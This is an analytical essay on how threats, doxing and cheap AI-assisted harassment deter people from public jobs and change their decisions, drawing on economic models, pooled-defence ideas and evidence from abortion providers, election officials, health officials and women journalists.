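*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models how threats affect the quality of public officials. Its title means "silver or lead", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges.

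The players are citizens, a recruiter and a pressure group. Citizens differ in ability, and a citizen of ability *a* would earn *a* in a private job. Public office pays a fixed wage *w*. Each citizen works out *V*, the value of the office to them after the pressure group has acted, and applies if *V* is at least *a*. The recruiter picks the most able applicant, whose ability is therefore *V*. Without a pressure group, *V* equals *w*.

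Once the official is in office, the group asks for a favour worth *π*. It offers a bribe *b* for granting the favour and threatens harm *p* for refusing. Giving in costs the official *c* in guilt and risk. The official gives in if

*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*

The group therefore offers *b* = *c* − *p*, the smallest bribe that works, and each extra euro of threatened harm saves it a euro. But with probability 1 − *γ*, an official can't give in, because they are incorruptible or being watched, and the group then has to pay for the punishment. The model assumes that officials believe the threat. The same economists' reputation game, described earlier, explains why they might.

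An official who refuses ends up with *w* − *p*, and one who gives in gets *w* + (*c* − *p*) − *c*, which is also *w* − *p*. The threat therefore lowers the value of the office by *p* whatever the official does, and nobody with ability above *w* − *p* applies.

If punishment becomes cheaper, the group replaces more of the bribe with threats, so *p* rises and the most able remaining applicants drop out. Some groups that used to find a favour too expensive to pursue will also start making threats.

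The next table shows an example with a wage of €50,000, a €10,000 cost of giving in and an 80 per cent chance that the official can give in. In this example, a bribe costs the group its face value, and doing twice as much harm costs four times as much.

| Cost of doing €1,000 of harm | Harm threatened | Bribe offered | Smallest favour worth pursuing | Value of the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | €1,000 | €9,000 | €9,500 | €49,000 |
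| €400 | €5,000 | €5,000 | €7,500 | €45,000 |
| €20 | €10,000 | none | €500 | €40,000 |

In the last row, the threat is enough without a bribe, as in an intimidation campaign. The fourth column matters most for mid-level targets. A favourable review is seldom worth €9,500 to the author of a journal article, but it may well be worth €500.

The last column applies to officials whom a group actually threatens, and applicants don't know whether they will be among them. If threats that each lower the value of a job by €10,000 reach one post in 250, the average loss is €40, and hardly anyone would choose a different career over that. If they reach every post, the average loss is the full €10,000. Threatening a few officials therefore can't deter many applicants unless the harm is extreme.

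Argentina's central bank struggled to recruit in 2002, when the banks it supervised often sued its regulators. Dal Bó and colleagues recount that two seats on its board were vacant during a banking crisis. Its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity for the bank's officials, partly because he had trouble attracting distinguished professionals, and resigned when Congress refused. The crisis itself may also have put candidates off.

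### Clerks, reviewers and inspectors

The assumption of a fixed wage is realistic for clerks and inspectors, because a manager usually can't raise the pay scale to reassure a nervous applicant. Journal reviewers and many software maintainers are unpaid, so for them *w* is only the satisfaction and standing they get from the work, and even a mild attack can outweigh it.

The model also assumes that people can escape the threats by working elsewhere. An inspector can work for a builder, and a reviewer can decline the paper. The assumption that recruiters pick the most able applicant is less realistic. A county that needs election clerks may take anyone willing, and threats would then lead to vacancies more than to a fall in quality.

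The model's weakest assumption for these jobs is that private pay measures ability, since a conscientious clerk may earn no more elsewhere than a careless one. In the model, threats don't drive out honest people in particular, because the group adjusts its bribe so that officials who give in lose exactly as much as those who refuse. If an attacker sends everyone the same threat and offers no bribe, people who give in lose *c* and people who refuse lose *p*, which is larger if the threat is effective. Those who know they would refuse then have the most reason to stay away, so saturation could deter honest applicants more than the model predicts.

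Poor recruitment can also sustain itself. In an extension of the model, weak officials enforce the law badly, which makes it cheaper to punish officials and further discourages able applicants. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that even a temporary crackdown on threats might improve matters permanently.

### Leaving early

People already in a job have more to lose by leaving than applicants have by not applying. They may have a pension to wait for and skills that are worth little elsewhere, so a small risk of attack seldom makes them leave. This fits Daniele's finding that, after murders of local politicians in southern Italy, education levels fell about a third as much among all elected politicians as among newcomers.

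Some incumbents may still have left. Newcomers made up 14 per cent of those elected, so a drop of 1 to 1.5 years in their schooling would at first lower the overall average by only about 0.2 years, but the measured drop was 0.4 to 0.5 years. Newcomers from a second election would account for part of the gap, and the estimate is too imprecise to show whether incumbents left.

In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded the resignation of 463 mayors. Two months later it had killed two of them and 222 had resigned, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. A former guerrilla called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient". Two murders alone would probably have frightened mayors nearby, but because of the demand, all 463 knew they were targets. Software can now send 463 personal threats for almost nothing, though it can't give the sender FARC's record of carrying out threats.

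When people leave public life, the opinions that remain may also change. CU Boulder Today's *Fear of political doxing may push some Americans out of public life* (2026) describes an experiment on doxing, publishing someone's personal information to intimidate or harass them. The researchers asked 300 Americans to imagine they had been nominated to their local school board, then showed each one a simulated attack built from their own views on abortion and details they had shared, such as their home town. More of them reacted with fear than with anger, and the frightened ones were less willing to continue. Anger sometimes made people want to stay.

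People with less firm views had stronger emotional reactions than those with the strongest convictions, contrary to what the researchers had expected, and were more likely to say they would withdraw. If real nominees behave the same way, a school board under broad attack would lose the members most open to persuasion and keep those with the firmest views. However, the participants only imagined being nominated, so they gave up nothing by saying they would withdraw.

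### When attacks become a routine cost

An employer can deal with a single attack when it happens. If a formal policy costs €100,000 a year to run and each attack takes up €500 of managers' time (illustrative figures), the policy saves money only when there are more than 200 attacks a year. Once adopted, it applies to all staff, including those who have never received a threatening message. The cheapest rules are probably those that keep staff out of public view, such as a ban on speaking to reporters.

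Hiring might change too. *Doxing, political affiliation, and type of information*, summarised in PsyPost's *Political doxing in the hiring process* (2024), describes two experiments on how people evaluate job applicants whose politics somebody has exposed. Doxing made evaluators less suspicious of the applicant in the first experiment and was associated with an expectation of future retaliation in the second. Employers may therefore worry less about what an attack reveals than about the trouble that could follow the new employee to work. They can avoid that trouble by hiring someone else if there are only a few victims, but if most people in the field have been attacked, they would have to hire from another field or give up the work that provokes attacks.

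Insurers respond to how often claims occur. Abraham (2025), in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance*, lists their main tools as pricing by risk, covering only part of a loss, excluding some claims and managing the client's conduct. The broker quoted in INN's *Why media liability insurance is crucial* expects outlets that do investigative work to pay more than general news outlets. Democracy Fund, an American foundation, describes newsrooms facing soaring rates, less cover and higher fees after legal action. A newsroom that loses its cover may drop an investigation even if its reporters are willing to take the risk.

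Insurance can also have the opposite effect. Tokio Marine HCC (2026), an insurer with a commercial interest in the claim, argues that its cover lets small production companies take on investigations they would otherwise have to abandon. But the cover comes with a legal review before broadcast, and a careful reviewer may cut some lawful material too.

Professional bodies could make similar changes. An inspectors' association that received thousands of complaints might advise its members to refer every contested building to a superior. That would protect the inspectors, but it would move the threats to a smaller number of superiors.

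### Families and colleagues

Suppose that an inspector knows 30 colleagues well and that attackers pick victims at random. If they have attacked a share *s* of the profession, the chance that she knows at least one victim is

1 − (1 − *s*)^30

If 20 of 5,000 inspectors are victims, the chance that an inspector knows one of them is 11 per cent. With 500 victims, it is 96 per cent. Most inspectors would hear of the 20 only through the news, but nearly all of them would know one of the 500 and could see how that person was coping.

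Relatives have less reason than the inspector to put up with the danger. Her husband doesn't get the satisfaction she gets from the job, and he may care more about who is watching the house. Many participants in the school board experiment worried about their families' safety as well as their own, according to CU Boulder Today. If one inspector in 250 is a victim, she can tell her worried husband that it is unlikely to happen to her, but she can't reassure him that way once it has happened to half her office.

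During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, protesters published private information about police officers and their families, which they saw as a way to hold officers accountable for alleged violence. Cheung, Risius and Fang (2024) analysed the posts and interviewed members of the force in *Pursuing Social Justice Through Doxing on Social Media*. They warn that such campaigns can perpetuate injustice as well as fight it. The officers' children, for example, were not responsible for anything the officers had done. In Hong Kong a large crowd did this work, but AI could give similar reach to an attacker without a crowd.

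### Records, bylines and pseudonyms

When a dossier cost thousands of euros, an ordinary clerk had little reason to worry about her entry in the property register. Even after news of an attack on a famous judge, she could reasonably think that nobody would spend that much on her. If a dossier costs a few dollars, she has reason to remove whatever she can. *Doxxing Safety Pt I* (Barnett, 2026), a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that doxxers can often use legal and accessible means, so the law may not stop them.

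Public records also help people investigate the powerful. When Eric Adams was running for mayor of New York in 2021, reporters doubted that he lived where he said he did. They checked campaign disclosures, tax filings and citation notices, and some published the addresses of his properties. *Thinking Outside the Dox* (2022) points out that most people would call this investigative reporting, while some privacy advocates might call it doxing. If thousands of frightened clerks persuaded legislators to seal such records, reporters would also find it harder to check a mayoral candidate's claims. Sealing only the records of people in junior posts would do less damage, though somebody would have to decide who qualifies.

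Identifying some pseudonymous accounts now costs only a few dollars, so people who debate under pseudonyms can protect themselves by deleting their accounts. Writers can leave their names off articles. But when people leave a forum, those who stay can become easier to identify. If half the inspectors who post there leave, anyone trying to identify one of the others has half as many candidates. The forum also loses the inspectors' knowledge, and because those who leave seldom explain why, they may seem to have just lost interest.

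### Lenient decisions

When a developer attacks one inspector as a warning to the rest, the others learn whom to fear. They may go easy on that developer and stay strict with everyone else. But if anyone can attack an inspector for $20, every applicant is a possible attacker, including the owner of a small café, and inspectors may become a little more lenient with everybody.

Nobody sees this happen, because each decision is defensible on its own. Suppose an inspector checks 400 buildings a year and used to fail 40 of them, but now passes 10 of those because she doesn't want the trouble (illustrative figures). Her yearly total already varies by about six up or down by chance, so her manager can't confidently tell that anything has changed. If 5,000 inspectors did the same, 50,000 buildings a year would pass that would previously have failed. To detect the change, an agency could have inspectors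 from elsewhere recheck a random sample without telling the owners who they are.

Argentina's bank supervisors are again the closest case. Dal Bó and colleagues quote the economists Gale and Vives, who observed that a supervisor without legal protection may let a troubled bank keep operating, or even help it, when the problem looks serious. That observation concerns incentives and doesn't measure how often supervisors were lenient. The supervisors also knew which banks might sue them, whereas a building inspector facing $20 attacks would have to guess who might attack.

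### Time lost to defence

Someone who isn't frightened still has to answer complaints. Dal Bó and colleagues mention that smear campaigns can make policymakers less effective by forcing them to spend time explaining themselves. This stretches the idea of a chilling effect, since the victim gives up work for lack of time rather than fear, but the attacker gets much the same result.

Lost time simply adds up with the number of victims. If 20 inspectors out of 5,000 did nothing all year except defend themselves, the profession would lose 0.4 per cent of its labour. If every inspector faced one complaint a month, and each took ten hours to answer, it would lose about 7 per cent, or some 340 staff-years. (These figures are illustrative.)

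A target who wins a lawsuit still loses the time spent fighting it. A political donor sued the American magazine Mother Jones, which won before the case went to trial. Idaho had no law that would have made the donor pay the magazine's costs, according to INN's *Why media liability insurance is key*. The donor also targeted a local newspaper reporter and the reporter's former partner, and the magazine paid for their defence, which its insurance didn't cover.

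### Are these old effects under new names?

Intimidation can change who enters politics without targeting many people, if the harm is terrible enough. One mafia murder lowered the schooling of new politicians in the same town, and probably in neighbouring towns too. A smear does far less harm than a murder, so smearing a few people takes only tens of euros off the value of a job. The resignations in Colombia also took just two murders, but the FARC had to threaten hundreds of mayors to get them.

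Insurers can react to one case as well. A jury verdict bankrupted the news site Gawker in 2016, and an executive at the insurer Hiscox said in IA Magazine's *Lawsuit Epidemic Triggers Pricing Increases for Publishers Liability* that the suit had "put a chilling effect through the market". A single lawsuit can cost a publisher's insurer many millions. But harassing an election clerk might lead to a claim of only a few thousand euros, so an insurer has no reason to change its prices for clerks until it sees many such claims.

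One murder at a federal judge's home was enough to bring in laws protecting addresses in public records, but those laws cover only a few occupations. Ordinary clerks would start withdrawing their details from those records only when they thought of themselves as possible targets. Fear has always spread through families, as it did in Hong Kong without AI, but it reaches most households in a profession only when there are many victims.

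The sceptic's case is weakest for lenient decisions and lost time. Officials have long gone easy on people they had reason to fear, but they would be lenient in general only if they feared almost anyone. Attacks on a few people, however severe, also can't use up a profession's working hours. None of the seven effects is new in kind, but cheap attacks could inflict more of them on a profession at once, for a few thousand dollars and without an army.

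### When pooled defence beats deterrence

Broad attacks have a weakness that rare ones don't, because a profession can see them coming and prepare. Suppose that refusing an attacker's demand brings an expected loss *L*, that giving in costs *m*, and that a common fund makes good a share *k* of the loss. A member does better to refuse if

(1 − *k*)*L* < *m*

In the earlier illustrative example, when everyone faced a mild attack, refusing cost each person $500 and giving in cost $400, so the fund would have to cover just over 20 per cent of the loss from refusing to make it worthwhile. When the attacker could ruin 20 careers and only 100 people refused, each refuser's expected loss was $10,000, and the fund would have to cover more than 96 per cent of it. Pooling therefore works best against mild attacks on many people, the kind AI has made cheapest.

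If all 5,000 members refuse and suffer a mild attack, covering a fifth of their losses costs about $500,000, or $100 per member. That is five times what the attacker spends, but most professional bodies could raise it. An attacker who gets nothing for the money may well stop.

Insurance is one way to pool the cost of legal defence. Schauer's cautious speaker kept quiet because a defence is expensive even for someone sure to win. Abraham shows that liability insurance pays for the defence of virtually all defamation and similar suits, valid or not, and that most individuals have such cover or can buy it. Insurance therefore removes much of that speaker's reason for silence. Freelance investigative reporters can get discounted policies through a few media organisations, although GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, warns that the cover is limited.

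People can also insure themselves against losses from harassment. In 2016 Chubb added $60,000 of cover for online harassment to a $70-a-year option on its home insurance, Fortune (2016) reported. Jain, Hrle and colleagues (2025), in *Why would money protect me from cyber bullying?*, examined 24 American and British personal cyber policies and found that 54 per cent covered cyberbullying. These policies can pay for lost wages, counselling and sometimes moving house. But some pay only if a doctor diagnoses a mental injury or the victim misses more than a week of work, which would exclude most mild attacks. Only 1.6 per cent of 584 people surveyed had any personal cyber cover.

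Saturation is also a bad risk for an insurer. Jain and colleagues explain that insurers most fear a single event that causes losses for many policyholders at once, because it can bankrupt the insurer. An attack on 5,000 inspectors in the same month is such an event. Commercial insurance is therefore better suited to exemplary attacks, and a profession facing saturation would probably need its employers or the government to back the fund.

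Shared services may achieve more than compensation would. The insurer Coalition offers organisations a deepfake response package that includes a forensic report, legal work to get the material taken down and help from a public relations firm. A shared office offering inspectors similar help could learn to recognise complaints that come from the same template. If this cut the time to answer each one from ten hours to half an hour (an illustrative guess), 10,000 complaints would take 5,000 hours instead of 100,000. An attacker could vary the wording, but would need to do more research to vary the underlying accusation.

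Institutions can also stop decisions from depending on one person. From 1980, a group of investigating magistrates in Palermo, the Antimafia Pool, shared information about their cases. The mafia murdered its founder, Rocco Chinnici, in July 1983, but the others carried on, and their work led to the largest organised crime trial in history, according to GI-TOC's *Once upon a time in Palermo* (2022). Pooling did less to protect the magistrates themselves. The judges Falcone and Borsellino, who had both belonged to the group, were also murdered.

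Deciding in groups is less useful against cheap attacks unless the votes are secret. A panel of five used to raise the cost of smearing everyone responsible from €95,000 to €475,000, but at $20 a person it raises the cost only from $20 to $100. If the panel votes in secret, the attacker can't tell who refused, and a frightened member can't prove they gave in, so giving in no longer protects them. But secrecy makes it harder for a builder who suspects an inspector of prejudice to challenge the decision, and it fails if someone leaks the votes.

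Legal immunity protects officials from hostile lawsuits at little expense, but it also protects corrupt officials. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, immunity reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones, but increases it where courts are good at this. A country with reliable courts would do better to pay its inspectors' legal bills than to grant them immunity.

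A fund can also pursue the attacker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that an authority trace a harmful AI agent to its owner by planting a marker in material the agent will read. One victim could hardly organise this, but a professional body that saw hundreds of similar attacks could ask for it, and a single successful trace would protect all its members. The method probably depends on help from the company that hosts the model, so it would do little against attackers who run models on their own computers.

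## What happened in professions already harassed in bulk

Several professions have faced near-saturation harassment, mostly without AI. They include abortion providers, election officials and public health officials in the United States, and women journalists around the world. Much of the harassment came from crowds, so it was often unplanned, and victims could not always stop it by changing a decision. Survey respondents were not asked whether they expected an attack if they made a particular decision, so nobody knows whether any of these professions was saturated in the sense used earlier.

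Most of the evidence consists of surveys and staffing figures. Two studies, one of clinics and one of Italian towns, make it easier to tell causes from coincidence.

### Violence against American abortion clinics

Anti-abortion activists carried out more than 300 arsons, bombings, acid attacks and murders against abortion providers in the United States between 1973 and 2003. Milder harassment was also common, and half of all clinics reported violence or harassment in 1993. In *Aftershocks*, Jacobson and Royer (2010) measured how the severe attacks affected the supply of abortions. They studied the first attack in each of 140 counties, using the same difference-in-differences method as Daniele's study of mafia murders in southern Italy.

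The abortion rate in attacked counties was nearly four times that in other counties with providers, so attackers did not choose counties at random. But when Jacobson and Royer compared attacked counties only with one another, the estimated effects were similar, though slightly smaller. Local newspapers also had not been writing more about abortion before the attacks, so a shift in local opinion is an unlikely explanation.

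After an attack, the number of clinics and doctors' offices offering abortions fell by 10 to 13 per cent relative to the number of women of childbearing age. The county's abortion rate fell by about 8 per cent. Both declines lasted for years.

Physical damage explains part of these declines, since a burnt-out clinic can't treat anyone. However, the declines were no larger where the damage was more expensive, and abortions also fell in counties with many other providers. After three murders or attempted murders, the number of clinic-based providers fell by more than 75 per cent. The attackers had targeted doctors who performed many abortions, yet the number of providers performing 30 to 399 a year fell by 72 per cent, which looks like fear among colleagues. Three cases are too few to estimate the size of this effect reliably.

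The attacks drove abortion providers out of some places, but most patients still got an abortion. The abortion rate rose in counties within 50 miles by enough to offset about 65 per cent of the fall in the attacked counties, and the estimate is imprecise enough that the true offset could be complete. Births in attacked counties rose by about 1 per cent seven to eleven months after an attack and then returned to normal. Jacobson and Royer estimate that there were 5,694 extra births, compared with 46,000 to 70,000 fewer abortions in those counties in the year after an attack.

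Providers in neighbouring counties did not withdraw, but in southern Italy new politicians probably became less educated in neighbouring towns too. This is likely because doctors in the next county gained patients after an attack, whereas a murder brought no such benefit to would-be councillors in the next town.

The study can't detect fear that spread nationwide, including among doctors in counties with no attacks, because its method subtracts whatever happened everywhere in the same year. By the early 2000s, the number of providers per woman in the United States was more than 40 per cent below its peak, and such fear may explain some of that decline.

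The main effects of saturation would be nationwide, so comparing counties leaves a serious gap. For example, a website called the Nuremberg Files listed more than 200 abortion providers with their photographs, addresses, number plates and family members. It came down in 2002 after lawsuits by Planned Parenthood and some of the doctors. If it frightened doctors everywhere, a comparison between counties would miss the effect.

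Picketing resembles the mild attacks that AI makes cheap more than arson does, but the evidence on it is weaker. Jacobson and Royer cite work by Alesha Doan, who found fewer providers in places with more protests and bomb threats, but only a weak link between protests and the abortion rate. In Buffalo, Catherine Cozzarelli and Brenda Major studied 300 women whom protesters had approached outside a clinic. Many were upset, but none changed her decision. Perhaps staff give way sooner because they face the protesters every working day, while a patient faces them once. But Doan compared different places at one point in time, and a town hostile to abortion may have both more protesters and fewer willing doctors.

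### Better pay and more attacks in Italian towns

In Italy, mayors and other members of a town's executive earn 28.6 per cent more if the town has over 5,000 residents. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) used this rule as a natural experiment. A town of 5,050 people should be much like a town of 4,950 apart from the pay, so if attacks jump at the threshold, pay is the likely cause.

The non-profit organisation Avviso Pubblico recorded 2,464 criminal attacks on public officials between 2014 and 2020. According to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), a summary of the version published in its journal in February 2026, executives just above the threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to be attacked than those just below it. The summary also gives the effect as 0.28 standard deviations, which implies that only about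 5 per cent of executives suffered any attack, so an increase of 6.3 points is large.

Better-paid officials were also more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, and Pulejo and Querubín argue that criminals attacked them because they refused more often. An official with a higher salary has more to lose from a corruption case. The "Plata o Plomo?" model predicts that better pay also attracts more capable candidates, but Pulejo and Querubín attribute the improvement to the behaviour of sitting officials, not to who took office. Perhaps the extra danger offset the extra pay for potential candidates.

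The finding makes any count of attacks harder to interpret, because a rise can mean that more people are refusing. The estimate applies to towns of around 5,000 people and relies on attacks that Avviso Pubblico heard about. It measures who gets attacked and does not show how the victims decided their next contract.

### American election officials

Supporters of Donald Trump's claim that the 2020 presidential election was stolen turned against the people who had run it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, emailed 8,760 local election officials for its *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). Of the 834 who answered, 32 per cent said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job. The survey's definition of abuse includes offensive comments and gestures, so the figure covers much more than intimidation.

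Only 14 per cent of election officials had received a threat, according to the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026). About two-thirds of those threatened had received a threat in person, usually at the office, and AI does little to make this easier. Even so, 63 per cent of officials were concerned that AI would make their job more difficult or dangerous, though the published results don't show how many have faced AI-made abuse.

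Staffing records avoid some of the problems of asking people. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, and two researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tracked more than 18,000 chief election officials in over 6,000 jurisdictions. They counted how many jurisdictions had a different official from four years earlier. States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025) reports that this share rose from about 28 per cent in 2004 to 40.9 per cent in 2024, the highest in at least 25 years.

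Much of that rise in turnover came before the threats. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover*, published in 2024 with data through 2022, described a steady increase over two decades with only a slight uptick after 2020. If turnover had kept rising at its average pace from 2004 to 2022, it would have reached about 40 per cent in 2024 anyway.

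Turnover rose faster in large jurisdictions, those with at least 100,000 residents of voting age, where false claims about the 2020 election were often concentrated. It went from 31 per cent in 2018 to nearly 46 per cent in 2024. In small jurisdictions it went from 27 to 40 per cent over twenty years. If that rise was even, it comes to about 4 points in six years, so turnover rose about 11 points more in large jurisdictions than in small ones over the period when harassment spread.

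This is the best sign that harassment drove election officials out, but a rough one. The rate in 2018 may have been unusually low, and the pandemic may have made big-city elections harder to run in other ways. Turnover also varies a lot from place to place. Public News Service (2024) reported that turnover in Nevada had held at 38 to 40 per cent, then passed 60 per cent after 2022.

### Public health officials during the pandemic

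For *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (2022), Julie Ward of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues combined news reports with a national survey of local health departments. They identified at least 1,499 experiences of harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. According to HealthDay (2022), 57 per cent of the 583 participating departments reported harassment. Ward and colleagues also counted 222 officials who left their positions, with harassment reported in 36 per cent of those cases.

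That 36 per cent, or about 80 people, doesn't measure how many officials harassment drove out. If 57 per cent of departments faced harassment and it had no effect on anyone's decision to leave, more than a third of departures would still come from harassed departments. The two percentages come from different kinds of data, so comparing them doesn't prove that harassment had no effect. Many officials may have left because of threats that no newspaper reported.

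Estimates of the problem's size also depend on what researchers count. A single abusive phone call to one employee is enough to put a whole department among the 57 per cent counted as harassed. Surveys cited in *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* found harassment among about 40 per cent of people in leadership positions, compared with 23 per cent of public health workers overall.

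Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge (2026), in *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, analysed 50 newspaper articles covering 87 incidents and found 28 officials who had resigned rather than face further harassment. They warn against treating such counts as rates. Their search terms included "resign", "quit" and "fire", so the sample was bound to contain many people who had left.

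The articles also show that a single departure can have several reasons. Tamalee St. James Robinson, a health officer whom a stranger wanted to fight in a duel, resigned while facing hostile posts, hate mail, protests outside her office and the workload of the pandemic. A director named Elliott cited the need to protect her children, but she had also received a promising nursing job offer. In 11 other instances, politicians fired the officials.

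### Women journalists

In 2020 the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ) and UNESCO surveyed women journalists about online violence, which covers abuse, threats, hacking and the publication of private details. ICFJ's *The Chilling* analyses answers from 714 women who chose to take part. Of these, 73 per cent had experienced online violence in their work, and 41 per cent had been targets of attacks that seemed to be part of organised disinformation campaigns.

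The women's responses to the abuse ranged from small adjustments to leaving the profession:

| Response to online violence, 2020 | Share of women journalists |
|---|---|
| Became less visible, for example by going off air or using a pseudonym | 38% |
| Censored themselves on social media | 30% |
| Withdrew from all online interaction | 20% |
| Missed work | 11% |
| Quit a job | 4% |
| Left journalism | 2% |

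Smaller sacrifices were generally more common, which fits the argument that mild attacks work best for extracting small concessions. The last figure is probably too low, because journalists who had left the profession would have been harder to reach through journalists' networks.

UN Women commissioned a follow-up survey in late 2025 that also included activists and other writers. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that 75 per cent of the women journalists had experienced online violence. The change from 2020 was not statistically significant, but the share who linked online violence to offline abuse, such as stalking or assault, rose from 20 to 42 per cent. A second report from the same survey, also titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), found that self-censorship on social media had risen from 30 to 45 per cent. In 2025, 22 per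 cent also censored themselves at work.

If these changes are real, women journalists became more frightened even though no more of them were targeted. A rise in physical danger could explain that, but so could a change in who answered the survey. The researchers again recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, and they say the results are not generalisable. They also analysed only the 874 people who answered all the key questions, out of 1,588 valid responses. A standard significance test can't rule out a change in who answered, because it assumes random samples.

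Of the 558 women who answered the survey's question about AI, 23.8 per cent said that, to the best of their knowledge, some of the abuse had involved AI. The share was 19 per cent among journalists, 28 per cent among activists and human rights defenders, and 30 per cent among writers and other public communicators. In an article about the survey, Posetti, Hellmueller and Williams instead describe the figure as 24 per cent of the women who had experienced online violence. Depending on which description is right, 17 to 21 per cent of all 641 women had noticed AI-assisted abuse.

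Victims often can't tell whether software wrote a message, so the true share could be higher or lower. Deepfakes and other manipulated images are easier to recognise, and 6 per cent of the women had been targeted with them. The published results do not compare self-censorship between women who had faced AI-assisted abuse and those who had faced other abuse, so the rise from 30 to 45 per cent is not evidence that AI silenced anyone, though AI may have contributed.

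### The five groups compared

The columns in this table do not measure the same thing for each group, so the percentages are not a ranking.

| Group | Exposure | Self-censorship or lost output | Departures | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US abortion providers | Severe violence in 14% of counties with providers; half of clinics reported violence or harassment in 1993 | Abortions down 8% in attacked counties, mostly made up nearby | Clinic-based providers down 10 to 13% in attacked counties | No data |
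| Italian town executives | 6.3 points higher just above the pay threshold | Better-paid officials prevented more corruption | No data | Better pay did not work by improving who took office |
| US election officials | 32% in 2026 | No data | 41% turnover over four years, from all causes | More than half fear trouble recruiting or keeping staff |
| US public health officials | 57% of responding departments | No data | 222 in under a year, 36% alongside harassment | No data |
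| Women journalists | 73% in 2020, 75% in 2025 | 45% on social media and 22% at work in 2025 | 4% quit a job and 2% left journalism, in 2020 | No data |

### Why the surveys can mislead

In the Brennan Center's 2026 survey, 32 per cent of election officials said they had faced harassment, but fewer than one in ten of those invited responded. The Center weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, which doesn't correct for harassed officials being more or less likely to respond than others in similar jurisdictions. For illustration, the true share would be 19 per cent if harassed officials were twice as likely to respond, and 48 per cent if they were half as likely because they were exhausted or afraid. Both figures fall outside the published margin of error of 3 points.

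According to the National Abortion Federation's *2024 Violence & Disruption Report*, many clinic staff have come to regard harassment and threats as normal, so they probably report fewer of them. Others lack the time to keep records. A profession that has faced abuse for decades may therefore report less of it than one that has just encountered it.

Surveys of people in a job miss those who have left it. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 officials have been harassed, half of those quit as a result, and their replacements have not been harassed. The next survey will find that the share who have been harassed has fallen from 40 per cent to 20, even though the attackers have succeeded. The share of election officials reporting harassment fell from 38 per cent in 2025 to 32 per cent in 2026. Harassment may have become less common, but with turnover above 40 per cent over four years, some of the fall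 could come from new officials replacing harassed ones.

Fears and plans are also poor measures of how many people actually leave. More than half of the election officials worried that harassment would make it harder to recruit or keep staff, but they were predicting what other people would do. *Insights from the front line* cites research linking harassment to a higher risk that public health workers were leaving or intended to leave. People who say they want to quit may stay for years because they have a mortgage or like their colleagues.

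People who do leave usually have more than one reason. Election offices were short of money before 2020, and health departments were short of staff before the pandemic. Someone who has worked twelve-hour days for three months may cope with the hours or the threats but not both. The resignation may then have no single clear cause. To estimate how many such people would have stayed without the threats, researchers would need to compare similar offices that faced different amounts of harassment, as Jacobson and Royer did with counties.

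The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who never applied, because staff surveys omit them and turnover data record only who took the job. According to Michigan Public's *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades* (2025), close to 60 per cent of replacement election officials had worked in elections before. That may be a good sign, but the share would also be high if outsiders had stopped applying and only deputies were left to choose from. Comparing the number of applications per vacancy before and after threats began would help show whether this happened.

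### Where the work went on

American elections are the clearest case of a service that continued despite widespread harassment. Michigan Public reports that almost nine in ten voters thought the 2024 election was run well. Departures did reduce experience, with the share of chief officials who had at least six years in the role falling from 60 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2024. But new chief officials had spent an average of eight years in an election office, typically as a deputy, according to another Public News Service (2024) report. Those deputies took the job after seeing what happened to their bosses.

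Attacks disrupted abortion services less where patients could go to another provider. Jacobson and Royer divided attacked counties into quarters by the number of providers per resident before the attack. Births did not rise afterwards in the quarter with the most providers, but rose by 1.3 to 1.4 per cent for a few months in the others. Counties with few providers also tended to have neighbours with few, so their residents had to travel further.

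Organisations with more resources also coped better. The number of clinics performing 400 to 999 abortions a year fell by about a third after an attack, while the number performing 1,000 or more hardly changed. The largest clinics often belonged to a national chain such as Planned Parenthood, which could pay for repairs and extra guards. Some clinics may have moved between size groups, so closures may not explain the whole difference.

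Other professions had less support. Only a quarter of the women journalists in the 2020 survey had told their employer about the abuse. Employers most often did not respond or gave advice such as to grow a thicker skin. Of the women in the 2025 survey who went to the police, only 10 per cent said charges followed, and 27 per cent said the police were reluctant or refused to investigate. Some of the pressure on health officials came from politicians who could dismiss them.

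Legal protection helps only while somebody enforces it. The federal Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act of 1994 made it a crime to obstruct abortion clinics. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* recounts that in 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under the act, and that the Justice Department said it would enforce the law for abortion clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". That year, incidents were more widely spread across the country and more providers experienced at least one.

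Attacks on every possible target would weaken the most effective of these defences. Patients could travel to clinics elsewhere because most counties had no attack, and an election office can promote a deputy who is willing to step in. Replacements are harder to find if attackers can threaten every clinic in the region, or the deputy as well as the chief. Many software projects depend on one or two volunteers and have no deputy. But mild attacks frighten people much less than arson, and election offices have kept finding experienced replacements through years of threats across the country.

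### Which chilling channels have evidence

The only measured evidence that intimidation makes people leave a profession early or avoid entering it comes from cases of extreme violence. Jacobson and Royer measured a loss of providers after attacks on clinics, though their figures combine people who stopped with people who never started. Daniele measured a change in who took office after mafia murders. For harassment by message, complaint or smear, the best evidence of an effect on staffing is the sharp rise in turnover in large election jurisdictions, which may have other causes.

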